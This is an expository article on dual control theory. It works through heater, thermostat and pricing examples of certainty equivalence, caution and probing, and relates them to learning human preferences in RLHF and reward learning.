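# Learning What People Want While Acting on It: A Dual Control View

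## The problem of acting and learning at once

Dual control is the branch of control theory that deals with systems whose properties are partly unknown at the start. Each action changes both the situation and what the controller will learn. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, set out the theory in 1960 with machines in mind. The same problem arises when software learns what a person wants while acting on its current guess, as in a household robot or a chatbot that its makers retrain on rounds of human ratings.

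Suppose an assistant sets the temperature of a living room each evening, in whole degrees. The occupant's ideal is either 20 or 22 degrees, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. Each evening's discomfort is the square of the gap between the room's temperature and the ideal, and the occupant complains only when the gap reaches two degrees. The best setting for tonight alone is 21, which gives a discomfort of 1 whichever ideal is right. But the occupant then says nothing in either case, so the assistant learns nothing and 21 is again the best setting tomorrow. Over thirty evenings, the discomfort adds up to 30. Setting 20 on the first evening gives a higher average discomfort of 2, because the discomfort is equally likely to be 0 or 4. It also reveals the ideal, since the occupant complains if it is 22 and stays silent if it is 20, so the assistant can avoid any discomfort on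 later evenings. From the third evening on, the total discomfort is lower on average than if the assistant had kept choosing 21.

The room example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *state* describes the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature. A *parameter* is a fixed quantity underlying the situation, here the occupant's ideal temperature. A *belief* is a probability distribution over what the assistant does not know, here half and half at the start. A *policy* is a rule that turns what the assistant knows into an action, and *reward* is the number the policy should maximize, here the discomfort with a minus sign. Control engineers usually use cost instead, which is reward with the sign reversed. The arrangement is a *closed loop* because actions depend on past observations, so the data depend on the policy.

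That dependence makes the learning hard. A parameter is *identifiable* if different values would produce different data, so that enough data can tell them apart. If the policy is always to choose 21, both ideals produce silence, and no number of evenings will distinguish them. For continuous parameters, *Fisher information* quantifies this by measuring how sharply the probabilities of the data change when the parameter changes slightly. Its inverse is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. *Persistent excitation* is continuing variation in the inputs that is sufficient to reveal every unknown parameter. With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) expresses persistent excitation as the requirement that this matrix be positive in every direction.

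The same paper scores a learner by its *regret*, the total reward lost compared with a policy that knew the parameters from the start. Over $N$ episodes,

$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J(\pi_n, \phi^*) - N \min_{\pi} J(\pi, \phi^*),$$

where $\phi^*$ is the true parameter, $\pi_n$ is the policy in episode $n$, and $J$ is the expected cost of a policy. The assistant that stays at 21 has a regret of 30 after thirty evenings, and the regret keeps growing. The one that tries 20 first has an average regret of 2, however long it runs. Wang, Lee and their co-authors prove that for a broad class of smooth systems regret can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of $N$, provided that the data from running the optimal policy would by themselves identify the parameters (and that the learner starts with some exploratory policy that identifies them too). Where the optimal policy is not so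 informative, their guarantee grows with the square root of $N$, which is much worse over a long run.

### Feldbaum's formulation

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) describes Feldbaum's idea that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards the objective and disturb it enough to learn how it behaves. Rantzer writes in *Dual Control Revisited*, "Control should be probing as well as directing." Feldbaum's contribution was to combine both tasks in a single optimisation.

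He began by moving the unknown parameter into the state. Suppose the room's temperature follows

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + \theta u_k + \xi_k,$$

where $u$ is the heater setting, $\xi$ is random noise, and $\theta$ is the heater's strength, which the controller does not know. Now treat the pair $(x, \theta)$ as the state of a larger system, one part of which never changes and never shows up on a sensor. This has a price. As Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the larger system is nonlinear even when the original one is linear. The product $\theta u$ was a constant times an action, and it is now a hidden part of the state times an action.

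Since the controller cannot see $\theta$, it carries a belief about it and updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every observation. The simplest model that still shows the difficulty comes from Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. There the sensor reading is $y = \theta u + e$, with Gaussian noise $e$ of variance 1 and no dynamics at all. If the belief about $\theta$ starts out Gaussian, it stays Gaussian, so two numbers describe it: a mean $m$ and a variance $P$. After the controller applies $u$ and reads $y$, they become

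$$m' = m + \frac{P u}{1 + P u^2}\,(y - u m), \qquad P' = \frac{P}{1 + P u^2}.$$

The mean moves in proportion to the prediction error $y - um$. The variance formula contains $u$ but not $y$, so the action alone determines, before any reading arrives, how much the controller will learn. Starting from a variance of 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance at 1, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

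What remains is to choose the action. Write $b$ for the belief and $c$ for the cost of a single step. The Bellman equation over beliefs, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is

$$V_t(x, b) = \min_u \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[c(x, u, \theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(x', b') \mid x, b, u\big] \Big\}.$$

$V_t(x,b)$ is the lowest expected total cost from time $t$ to the end, for a controller in state $x$ with belief $b$. The immediate cost is an average over the belief because $\theta$ is unknown. The future cost is the value of the next state $x'$ and the next belief $b'$, both random until the next observation comes in. The action influences the future cost by moving the state and by determining how sharp the next belief will be. Control theorists call the influence through the belief the *dual effect*. The controller solves the equation backwards from the last step,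 after which the future cost is zero.

In the living room example, information has no use when only one evening is left, so the best setting is 21 and the value is 1. With more evenings left, one option gives a loss of 1 tonight and the same problem tomorrow, while the other gives a loss of 2 tonight and none afterwards. The value is therefore 2 however long the horizon. The equation contains no separate reward for gaining information. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) stresses that the optimal policy reduces uncertainty only as far as doing so improves expected performance.

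The equation also distinguishes dual control from ordinary adaptive control, which learns only from whatever its actions happen to produce. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, base the distinction on the use of future measurements. A dual controller uses the probabilities of readings it has not yet taken to estimate their value in advance. Computer scientists call the conflict between acting and learning exploration versus exploitation, and often study it in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Rantzer lists three difficulties that dual control adds to these problems: actions can change later opportunities to learn, measurements are often incomplete, and the real system may have dynamics that the model leaves out.

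The equation is easy to write down but usually intractable. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, says of the field's first decades that the optimal solution is straightforward to characterise but numerically demanding, which is why engineers have devised so many suboptimal substitutes. Solving the equation is hard because $V_t$ must be computed for every possible belief, and minimisations and averages alternate at every step. Klenske and Hennig work through a scalar system with one unknown over two steps. Even there, the best second action involves a ratio of polynomials in the first action and the unknown parameter, and the average required for the first step has no closed form. Bar-Shalom and Tse found the optimum of a similar two-step problem by brute force, with 10,000 simulated runs for each candidate first action.

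A grid of beliefs is practical only when there are few parameters. A Gaussian belief about one parameter takes two numbers, so 50 grid points per number gives 2,500 beliefs. With three parameters the belief takes nine numbers (three means, six variances and covariances), and the grid has about $2 \times 10^{15}$ points. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, recall that finding the best policy under partial observation, or even an approximately best one, is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Some special cases are easier, but even the one-parameter model of Wang and colleagues, which has no dynamics, generally has no closed-form solution.

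### When the best guess is good enough

The standard shortcut is *certainty equivalence*: act as if the current best estimate were the truth. The assistant that stays at 21 does this. In one famous case the shortcut is exactly optimal. Suppose the controller knows the dynamics, they are linear, the cost is quadratic, and all noise is Gaussian. Only the state is uncertain, because the sensors are noisy. For this linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem the best action is

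$$u_t = -K_t\,\mathbb{E}[x_t \mid \text{data so far}],$$

where $K_t$ is the same gain that would be optimal if there were no noise and the controller could see the state perfectly. An engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately and join them at the end.

The reason is that no action in this problem yields more information than any other. In a small example from Corva, a state starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and each step adds the action plus noise of variance 1. Whether the action is 0 or 2, the predicted variance is 2, and a sensor with noise of variance 1 supplies 0.55 nats of information (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). If the sensor instead gets worse with distance, so that its noise has variance $1 + x^2$, staying put still yields 0.55 nats, but moving to 2 yields only 0.17. The dynamics are still linear and the noise is still Gaussian at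 every point, but the action now affects how well the controller will know the state, so the separation no longer holds. An unknown heater strength has the same effect.

Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse had turned this into a general claim: in linear-quadratic problems, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control cannot affect the covariance of the estimation error. The "if" stands. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof of the "only if" and gave a counterexample, so an action can influence uncertainty and certainty equivalence can still be optimal. Wang and colleagues look for the exact boundary in their scalar model, one step at a time. They find that information has no value at a given step when the future cost $J(m,P)$ solves a heat equation, which in their notation amounts to

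$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2}.$$

Within the class the paper treats, functions of this kind are averages, over the belief, of a cost that depends on $\theta$ alone. A controller facing such a cost would learn from its readings how large the cost will be, but could not use that knowledge to reduce it. Ignorance therefore matters if and only if knowing more would change later decisions.

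Bozkurt and colleagues identify another limitation directly relevant to learning from people. Suppose the controller can take an action that reveals the true state but carries a small penalty. A certainty-equivalent policy will never choose that action, because it treats the estimate as exact, so checking the estimate has no calculated benefit. An assistant built this way would never ask the occupant which temperature is right, however small the penalty for asking.

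### From heaters to people

*Reward learning* uses a person's choices, corrections, ratings or behaviour to estimate a numerical measure of what they want. Feldbaum's formulation still applies, except that the unknown parameter is in the objective, and the dynamics may be fully known. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets up the problem this way, as a game in which the human knows the reward parameter $\theta$, the robot does not, and the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward.

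| | Regulator | Reward learner |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | how strongly the heater acts | what the occupant wants |
| Observation | a thermometer reading | a complaint, a correction, a choice between two options |
| Certainty equivalence | treat the estimated strength as exact | maximise the estimated reward as if it were the true one |
| Uninformative action | leave the heater off | act so that the person's response would be the same whatever they wanted |

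Moving the unknown from the dynamics to the objective can remove an immediate reason for caution. When an unknown multiplies the action, as heater strength does, larger actions are riskier, so uncertainty gives a reason to hold back. But when the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, its average over the belief equals its value at the average weights, so uncertainty alone does not change the best immediate action. The same holds in the living room, where the expected discomfort at setting $u$ is $(u - m)^2 + P$. The variance $P$ adds the same discomfort at every setting, so the best setting for tonight is still the mean $m$. In such problems, any reason to depart from the best guess has to come from the future cost.

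The reward learner also needs a model of how people respond, to play the part that the sensor model plays in engineering. The usual choice for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), a person who sees a prompt $x$ and two responses prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

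Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 4 gives it a 98% chance. To fit a reward function, developers collect pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ and minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$.

How informative a comparison is depends heavily on which pair the person sees. In the living room example, with reward measured in squared degrees, an occupant whose ideal is 20 degrees chooses 20 over 22 with 98% probability, while one whose ideal is 22 does so with 2% probability. Both choose 21 over 25 more than 99.9% of the time. If the ideal can be any temperature and is in fact 21, the Fisher information about it is 4 per answer for the pair 20 and 22, and about 0.000007 for the pair 21 and 25. Reducing the standard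 error to a tenth of a degree would therefore take around 25 answers with the first pair and some 14 million with the second.

Some facts about the reward stay hidden whatever the pair. Add the same constant to every reward, and every Bradley-Terry probability stays the same. A change in the parameters that leaves the data under the current policy unchanged is an *invisible direction*. This one is usually also a *harmless direction*, a change that leaves the best policy unchanged, since the best of several options is still the best after all of them gain five points. Usually, but not always. In a task that ends when the robot finishes, a constant bonus for every step makes dawdling pay, and comparisons between equally long stretches of behaviour cannot reveal the bonus. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) runs into a problem of this kind with a constant shift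 in reward, and in one analysis adds 50 artificially labelled pairs to each dataset to compensate. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of a model on people's judgements of its behaviour.)

### Where people differ from plants

The system an engineer controls, called the plant, is in some ways easier to learn about than a person. If a regulator has a wrong model of its heater, it measures the temperature missing the target, which is the error it is meant to minimise. A reward learner usually never observes the reward. In RLHF it commonly receives preferences instead because, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) explains, annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to give either an absolute score. A wrong reward estimate can therefore persist unnoticed, because the system does well by that estimate. Inferring the reward also depends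 on a model of how people choose, which may be wrong. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried assuming that people compare stretches of behaviour by the total reward in each. On some of its human datasets, that assumption often failed to recover a reward function good enough for near-optimal behaviour.

People, unlike thermometers, also respond to being studied, and may change their behaviour to teach the controller something. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) model a human who considers what the robot will infer from each action, and a robot that takes this into account when interpreting the actions. Such behaviour can help, since a deliberate demonstration may be far more informative than ordinary behaviour. But the same action then carries different information depending on what the person expects the robot to infer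 from it, and a robot that models those expectations wrongly will draw the wrong conclusion.

People's wants change, sometimes because of the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of psychology on this in *Constructive Alignment*. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate, so even asking people what they want can influence what they want. In Feldbaum's basic setup, $\theta$ is unknown but fixed. Kanwal and Tran instead model a person's preferences $\theta_t$ as a changing part of the state, and both the system's actions and the way it presents options influence $\theta_{t+1}$. Control engineers are used to hidden states that drift, but here the drifting state also defines success, and the Bellman equation does not determine whether to score an outcome by the person's earlier or later preferences.

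### Who has drawn the comparison

Few works explicitly connect dual control to learning human preferences. Hu and Fisac come closest, treating a driver's intentions and preferences as hidden states. They write the Bellman recursion over the joint belief and approximate it, because the exact version is intractable in all but the simplest cases.

In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, the comparison is mostly looser. In a post on human-AI interaction, Rohin Shah compares data from humans to a car's sensors. A car with every turn of the wheel planned before it left San Francisco would never reach Los Angeles, but a car with sensors can correct its errors along the way. Shah notes that the analogy is imperfect because the driver knows the destination, while people may not know their own goals. He argues for having feedback but does not address Feldbaum's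 question of which actions make the feedback informative. Kanwal and Tran do use the formal language of control, though their main concern is limiting a system's influence on preferences.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research needs formal control theory but often uses it only implicitly or not at all. The paper suggests adaptive control and estimation, among other remedies, to make better use of limited human supervision. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work connecting control and large language models, and notes that recent reviews of RLHF describe human preference feedback as a closed-loop signal.

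Explicit comparisons are few, but there is more work on the problem than they suggest, because other fields study it under other names. Klenske and Hennig identify dual control with what machine learning calls Bayesian reinforcement learning. Corva finds that researchers in active inference, a theory in which agents act partly to reduce their own uncertainty, rediscovered the certainty-equivalence result some fifty years later. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls selecting informative comparisons a central challenge of RLHF, uses tools from experimental design to select them, and lists tractable methods for doing so among the open problems. The computational obstacle carries over too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that optimal strategies are generally intractable for a robot helping a person whose goal it does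 not know, because exact solutions require planning under partial observation. To avoid this, they identify a class of games in which the person's first move can reveal the goal.

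## A regulator that does not know its own strength

Suppose a heater at setting $u$ raises a room's temperature by $bu$ degrees. A regulator has to produce a rise of exactly 1 degree at every step, and it does not know $b$. Each thermometer reading is $y = bu + e$, with noise of variance 1 as in the one-parameter model of Wang and colleagues, and each step costs $(y-1)^2$. The belief about $b$ is again Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $P$. The expected cost of a step is then

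$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-1)^2\big] = (mu-1)^2 + Pu^2 + 1.$$

The first term is the miss that would remain if the estimate were exact. The second comes from not knowing $b$, and it grows with the input because the input multiplies any error in the estimate. The last term is noise, which no input can remove.

Certainty equivalence leaves out the second term, while *cautious control* minimises the whole sum:

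$$u_{\text{CE}} = \frac{1}{m}, \qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = \frac{m}{m^2+P}.$$

Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, derives the same kind of law for a slightly different plant and notes that it becomes the certainty-equivalent law as $P$ goes to zero. But with $m = 0.5$ and $P = 1$, the certainty-equivalent input is 2, with an expected cost of 5, while the cautious input is 0.4, with an expected cost of 1.8. Leaving the heater off has an expected cost of 2, so acting on the best guess is worse here than doing nothing.

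The larger input from certainty equivalence gives 25 times more information about $b$, though. The Fisher information in one reading is $u^2$, which is 4 for the larger input and 0.16 for the cautious one. One step at the larger input cuts the variance from 1 to 0.2, while one cautious step cuts it only to 0.86. Neither rule accounts for the value of this information, so certainty equivalence learns more here only by accident.

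Bar-Shalom and Tse formally defined the dual effect in 1974, and *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) restates their definition. In its second-order form, a control has no dual effect if the covariance of the estimation error, given the data, does not depend on past inputs. In the heater problem the next variance is $P/(1+Pu^2)$, which depends on the input $u$, so there is a dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample also has a dual effect but gives no reason to probe. Its sensor shows only the sign of the state, and only at every second step. The state starts centred on zero, so the certainty-equivalent input is zero. That input also keeps both signs equally likely, which is when learning the sign helps most.

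### The turn-off phenomenon

Caution greatly slows learning when the estimate is small compared with its uncertainty. With $m = 0.05$ and $P = 1$, the cautious input is about 0.05, and the regulator would need some 400 readings at that input to halve the variance. A single reading at an input of 1 would be enough. Uncertainty about whether the heater does anything keeps the input small, and a small input yields little information to reduce that uncertainty. Control engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*, a name used at least as early as Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). In the limiting case described by Klenske and Hennig, the cautious input tends to zero as the variance grows, and the next variance tends to the current one, so the controller neither acts nor learns.

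Turn-off mostly causes delay if $b$ never changes, but it is more serious if $b$ drifts. A cautious step lowers the variance by less than $m^2$, however large $P$ is, so with $m = 0.05$ the reduction is below 0.0025. If drift in the heater's strength adds more variance than that at each step, the uncertainty rises, the input shrinks, and the next reading is even less informative. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, therefore recommends cautious controllers only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so.

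A controller can also respond to uncertainty with a large input. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) considers a controller designed for the worst case instead of the average one, when the size of its input's effect is known but the direction is not. The problem puts no penalty on inputs and has an exact solution. Once the data favour one model strongly enough, the controller acts as if that model were true. Until then, it adds a random component to its input. The mean square of the input is the same in both cases, and only its average depends on the strength of the evidence. With no evidence, the controller pushes at full strength in a random direction instead of turning off.

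### What caution and probing are worth

Bar-Shalom and Tse compared several controllers on a two-step problem in which a constant push of known size drives the state away from its target and the controller's gain is unknown. They split the expected cost of the first input into a deterministic part, a caution part and a probing part. In their first case, the deterministic part is lowest at an input of 2.53, the certainty-equivalent choice. A larger input makes the next state more uncertain because the gain is unknown, which raises the caution part. It also improves the gain estimate for the second step, which lowers the probing part. With all three parts included, the best first input is 1.63.

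The table gives the average costs in all seven cases. The cautious controller here accounts for its current uncertainty but not for what it may learn.

| Case | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Bar-Shalom and Tse's dual approximation | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| II | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| III | 18.47 | 14.55 | 15.07 | 14.54 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
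| V | 2.11 | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
| VI | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| VII | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In case II, caution alone captures 99% of the possible improvement over certainty equivalence, and probing adds almost nothing. Case IV has the same settings except that the prior mean of the gain is zero. The controller then has no idea which way its input pushes. Certainty equivalence and caution both choose an input of zero, learn nothing about the gain, and choose zero again at the second step. Two other published learning algorithms in the comparison did the same. The optimal controller starts with an input of 1.67 and reduces the cost by 27%. (An input of −1.67 would do equally well, since the belief is symmetric.)

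Bar-Shalom and Tse say that caution dominates probing in every case except the fourth, but their numbers suggest that the seventh is another exception. It has no penalty on the state after the first step, and the best first input was 0.85, against 0.34 for certainty equivalence and 0.49 for caution. The comparison also gives little support for sophisticated methods, since their dual approximation did worse than plain caution in six of the seven cases. They attribute plain caution's good performance to the short horizon, and a single remaining step does leave little time to use new information. In a later report, *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, Bar-Shalom (1985) describes a classification of problems by whether caution or probing dominates, meant to show in advance where a sophisticated algorithm is worth using.

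Longer horizons need more computation, even with one unknown. Åström and Helmersson computed the optimal control law in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986), for a plant whose output accumulates its inputs. After rescaling, two numbers describe the controller's situation: the current error relative to the noise, and the estimated gain relative to its own uncertainty. Åström shows solutions for 3 and 30 steps and points out a jump in the optimal policy. The jump is probably related to a finding in Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, where the average cost has two minima, one on either side of zero. When two distant inputs are almost equally good, a slight change in the belief can switch the best choice from one to the other.

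### Moving the unknown into the reward

Now suppose the regulator knows its heater perfectly but not what the occupant wants. If the reward is linear in the unknown, as when it is a sum of known features with unknown weights, the best immediate action depends only on the mean of the belief. The same is true of whole sequences of actions when the dynamics are known. A proof in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that value is linear in rewards, so the policy that is optimal for the average reward function also minimises expected regret. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) has the equivalent result for expected return. Both results assume that the belief stays fixed. *EUBRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning's counterpart of certainty equivalence, the "mean MDP" (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions), in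 which the agent plans with its belief frozen, then acts, updates the belief and plans again.

The regulator's caution comes from the $b^2u^2$ term in its cost. The average of $b^2$ is $m^2 + P$, which is more than the square of the average, and the cautious law is $m$ divided by the average of $b^2$. Caution therefore corrects for averaging a nonlinear function of the unknown that multiplies the action. A reward that is linear in its unknown parameters has no such function, so the caution disappears. If a reward model is nonlinear in its parameters, as a neural network is, the safe shortcut is to average the predicted rewards, because predicting from the average parameters can give a different answer.

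The argument also assumes a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average reward. If the agent instead maximises the expected value of the reward $\theta u - u^2/2$ minus $\lambda/2$ times its variance, the best action becomes $m/(1+\lambda P)$, which shrinks as uncertainty grows, much as the cautious regulator's input does. Some methods are risk-averse by design. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites work that uses a belief over rewards to optimise conditional value-at-risk, an average over only the worst outcomes, to limit potential damage.

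For a risk-neutral agent with a linear reward, then, the whole gap between certainty equivalence and dual control is probing. An example made for this text shows how large the gap can be. The reward for action $u$ is

$$\theta u - \tfrac{1}{2}u^2,$$

the belief about $\theta$ starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and after each action the agent observes $\theta u$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. An agent that knew $\theta$ would choose $u = \theta$ and earn 0.5 per step on average. The certainty-equivalent agent chooses the mean of its belief, which is 0. The feedback is then pure noise, so the mean stays at 0, and the agent earns nothing and learns nothing forever.

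With one later step to come, a first action $u$ costs $u^2/2$ on average. The feedback reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+u^2)$. The new mean is correspondingly spread around zero, with variance $u^2/(u^2+\sigma^2)$, and choosing that mean as the second action earns half its square. The expected total is

$$V(u) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u^2}{u^2+\sigma^2} - u^2\right).$$

For $\sigma$ below 1, the maximum is at $u^2 = \sigma(1-\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the best first action is 0.5 (or −0.5), which loses 0.125 immediately and gains 0.25 later, for a net gain of 0.125. When $\sigma$ is 1 or more, the feedback is so noisy that any probe loses more than it gains, and the certainty-equivalent action is optimal.

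Probing is more useful when the agent will use the updated estimate for more steps. If $N$ later steps use it without further learning, the first term in the bracket is multiplied by $N$, and the best probe satisfies $u^2 = \sigma(\sqrt{N}-\sigma)$ for a net gain of $(\sqrt{N}-\sigma)^2/2$. Probing helps only when $\sigma$ is below $\sqrt{N}$, so with $\sigma = 3$ it does not help for any $N$ up to 9. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $N = 30$, the best probe is about 1.6 and gains 12.4, compared with 15 for full knowledge over those steps. These figures understate what an agent can achieve, because it would also learn from the later actions.

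A prior mean near zero is not much better than the special case of exactly zero. If the mean is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the certainty-equivalent agent needs about 25 readings at its initial action to halve the variance, while a single probe at 0.5 is enough. Over many steps, such an agent may recover by accident or settle permanently on a wrong estimate, as some sellers do when they learn demand from their own prices.

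### Implicit and explicit methods

Practical dual controllers fall into two families. According to *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), the label "implicit" goes back to a survey by Filatov and Unbehauen. *Implicit* methods approximate the Bellman equation, so probing arises only from its anticipated effect on later costs. *Explicit* methods simplify the problem and then add a separate term that rewards information. In Ritschel's notation, an explicit controller minimises

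$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{t+1}-w_{t+1})^2 + \rho f(P_{t+1})\big],$$

where $w$ is the target, $f$ measures the remaining uncertainty and $\rho$ is a weight that the designer picks.

The difficulty is choosing the weight. In the reward example, the value of a first action is $-u^2/2 - (N/2)P'$ plus a constant, where $P'$ is the variance after the feedback. An explicit bonus with weight $N/2$ would therefore be exactly right, and the correct weight falls as time runs out. *An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking* (2022) likewise notes that, for finite horizons in general, probing brings less benefit as the end approaches. A controller with a fixed weight will probe too little at the start, too much at the end, or both.

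A badly chosen weight can do worse than that and leave the controller with no best input. Ritschel gives a bonus for which the best input has a formula, which for the heater problem reduces to $u = m/(m^2-\rho P)$, where $\rho$ is the weight. Setting $\rho = -1$ gives cautious control, $\rho = 0$ gives certainty equivalence, and positive values give active learning. With $m = 0.5$ and $P = 1$, a weight of 0.1 raises the input from 2 to 3.3. At weights of 0.25 or more there is no best input, because the bonus grows at least as fast as the penalty for missing the target. Cruder remedies for turn-off avoid such formulas and instead set a minimum input size, limit the uncertainty, or add a test signal. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) notes that many approximate dual controllers start from the cautious law and add probing to it.

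Implicit methods need no such weight but take more computation, a trade-off that *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) describes in choosing an implicit method. They can also unintentionally stop probing. Many planners save time by computing a fixed sequence of future inputs, as though later measurements would not change them. *A unifying vision of Particle Filtering and Explicit dual Model Predictive Control* (2023) points out that this destroys the implicit dual effect, since information has no value to a plan that cannot respond to it. An explicit term still encourages probing under this simplification, which is a good reason to use one.

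Klenske and Hennig compared an implicit and an explicit dual controller in simulation, with 50 runs per controller in each of four experiments. One task was to hold a cart still on a slope of unknown shape and later move it precisely, with a period in between when position did not matter. The implicit controller waited until that period to explore heavily. The explicit one, which added an exploration bonus to certainty equivalence, explored throughout. The average costs were 1.96 for the implicit controller, 2.64 for the explicit one and 2.49 for certainty equivalence without a bonus. In another experiment, the controllers assumed that the parameters drifted, and one parameter stopped mattering partway through. The explicit controller kept re-exploring parameters whose uncertainty had grown, and its cost was 84.91, against 1.62 for the implicit controller and 1.76 for certainty equivalence.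 The bonus raised the cost in all four experiments. Some of the increase must be due to the chosen weight, since a controller with a bonus weight near zero would behave like certainty equivalence.

*Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) cites this wasted checking as a reason to prefer an implicit planner, an approach that others have used to learn how nearby drivers behave. But *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes refinements to the explicit bonus that weight each uncertainty by its relevance to the cost.

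A recent method for unknown rewards falls somewhere between the families. In *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a reward that is linear in the unknown, but their controller minimises the expected squared distance to the unknown best operating point instead of maximising the reward. They split this distance into a tracking term and an uncertainty term. In tests on finding a vehicle's most efficient cruising speed, the controller needed at most 83 microseconds per decision on a typical embedded processor and had lower cumulative regret than an earlier version of the same approach.

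If a Gaussian belief replaces the set of parallel estimates that Dong and colleagues use, the objective in the reward example becomes $u^2 + \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+u^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ its minimum is at 0.5, the same first action as in the two-step problem. The uncertainty term is closer to an explicit bonus than it appears from the derivation. Averaged over all possible readings, the expected squared distance is $u^2 + 1$ however much the agent learns, because movement in the estimate offsets any fall in the variance. The method uses only the predicted reading, which leaves out this movement, so the fall in variance counts as a gain. In the example, this amounts to valuing information as if exactly one later step would use it, however long the drive is.

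## A seller who learns what buyers will pay

A seller who asks 10 euros for a mug is also testing what the customer will pay. If the customer buys, the seller earns 10 euros and learns that the mug was worth at least that much to them; otherwise the seller earns nothing and learns that it was worth less. Over many customers, the seller builds up an estimate of the demand curve, which gives the share of people willing to pay each price. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) opened an economic literature on how to set prices while learning demand.

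A seller has an advantage over most reward learners because it observes its own reward, the revenue, after every offer. But revenue at one price reveals little about revenue at another, so a seller can settle on a poor price and never see evidence that it is poor.

### How an estimate gets stuck

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study certainty equivalence in a very simple model:

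$$y_t = \theta x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Suppose a shop has charged the same price for years and knows how much it sells at that price. Then $x$ can stand for a discount from the usual price (or a price rise, if negative), $y$ for the extra sales, $\theta$ for buyers' sensitivity to price, and $\varepsilon$ for noise. After each period the seller estimates $\theta$ by least squares and computes the next control from the estimate:

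$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} x_s y_s}{\sum_{s \le t} x_s^2}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \psi(\hat\theta_{t+1}).$$

The function $\psi$ gives the control that would be best if the estimate were exactly right.

In Keskin and Zeevi's first example, the true $\theta$ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The first control is 1, and every later control is the current estimate of $\theta$ minus 1, so the right control is 2.5 minus 1, or 1.5. They simulated 2,000 paths of 10,000 periods each. On 20% of the paths the estimate settled at 1, and on those paths it was still at 1 after 30,000 periods.

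When the estimate of $\theta$ is 1, the control is zero, so the seller concludes that the usual price is already right and offers no discount. Then $\theta x$ is zero whatever $\theta$ is, so sales differ from their usual level only by noise, and least squares leaves the estimate where it was. Every change in $\theta$ is then an invisible direction, which matters because the best discount depends on $\theta$.

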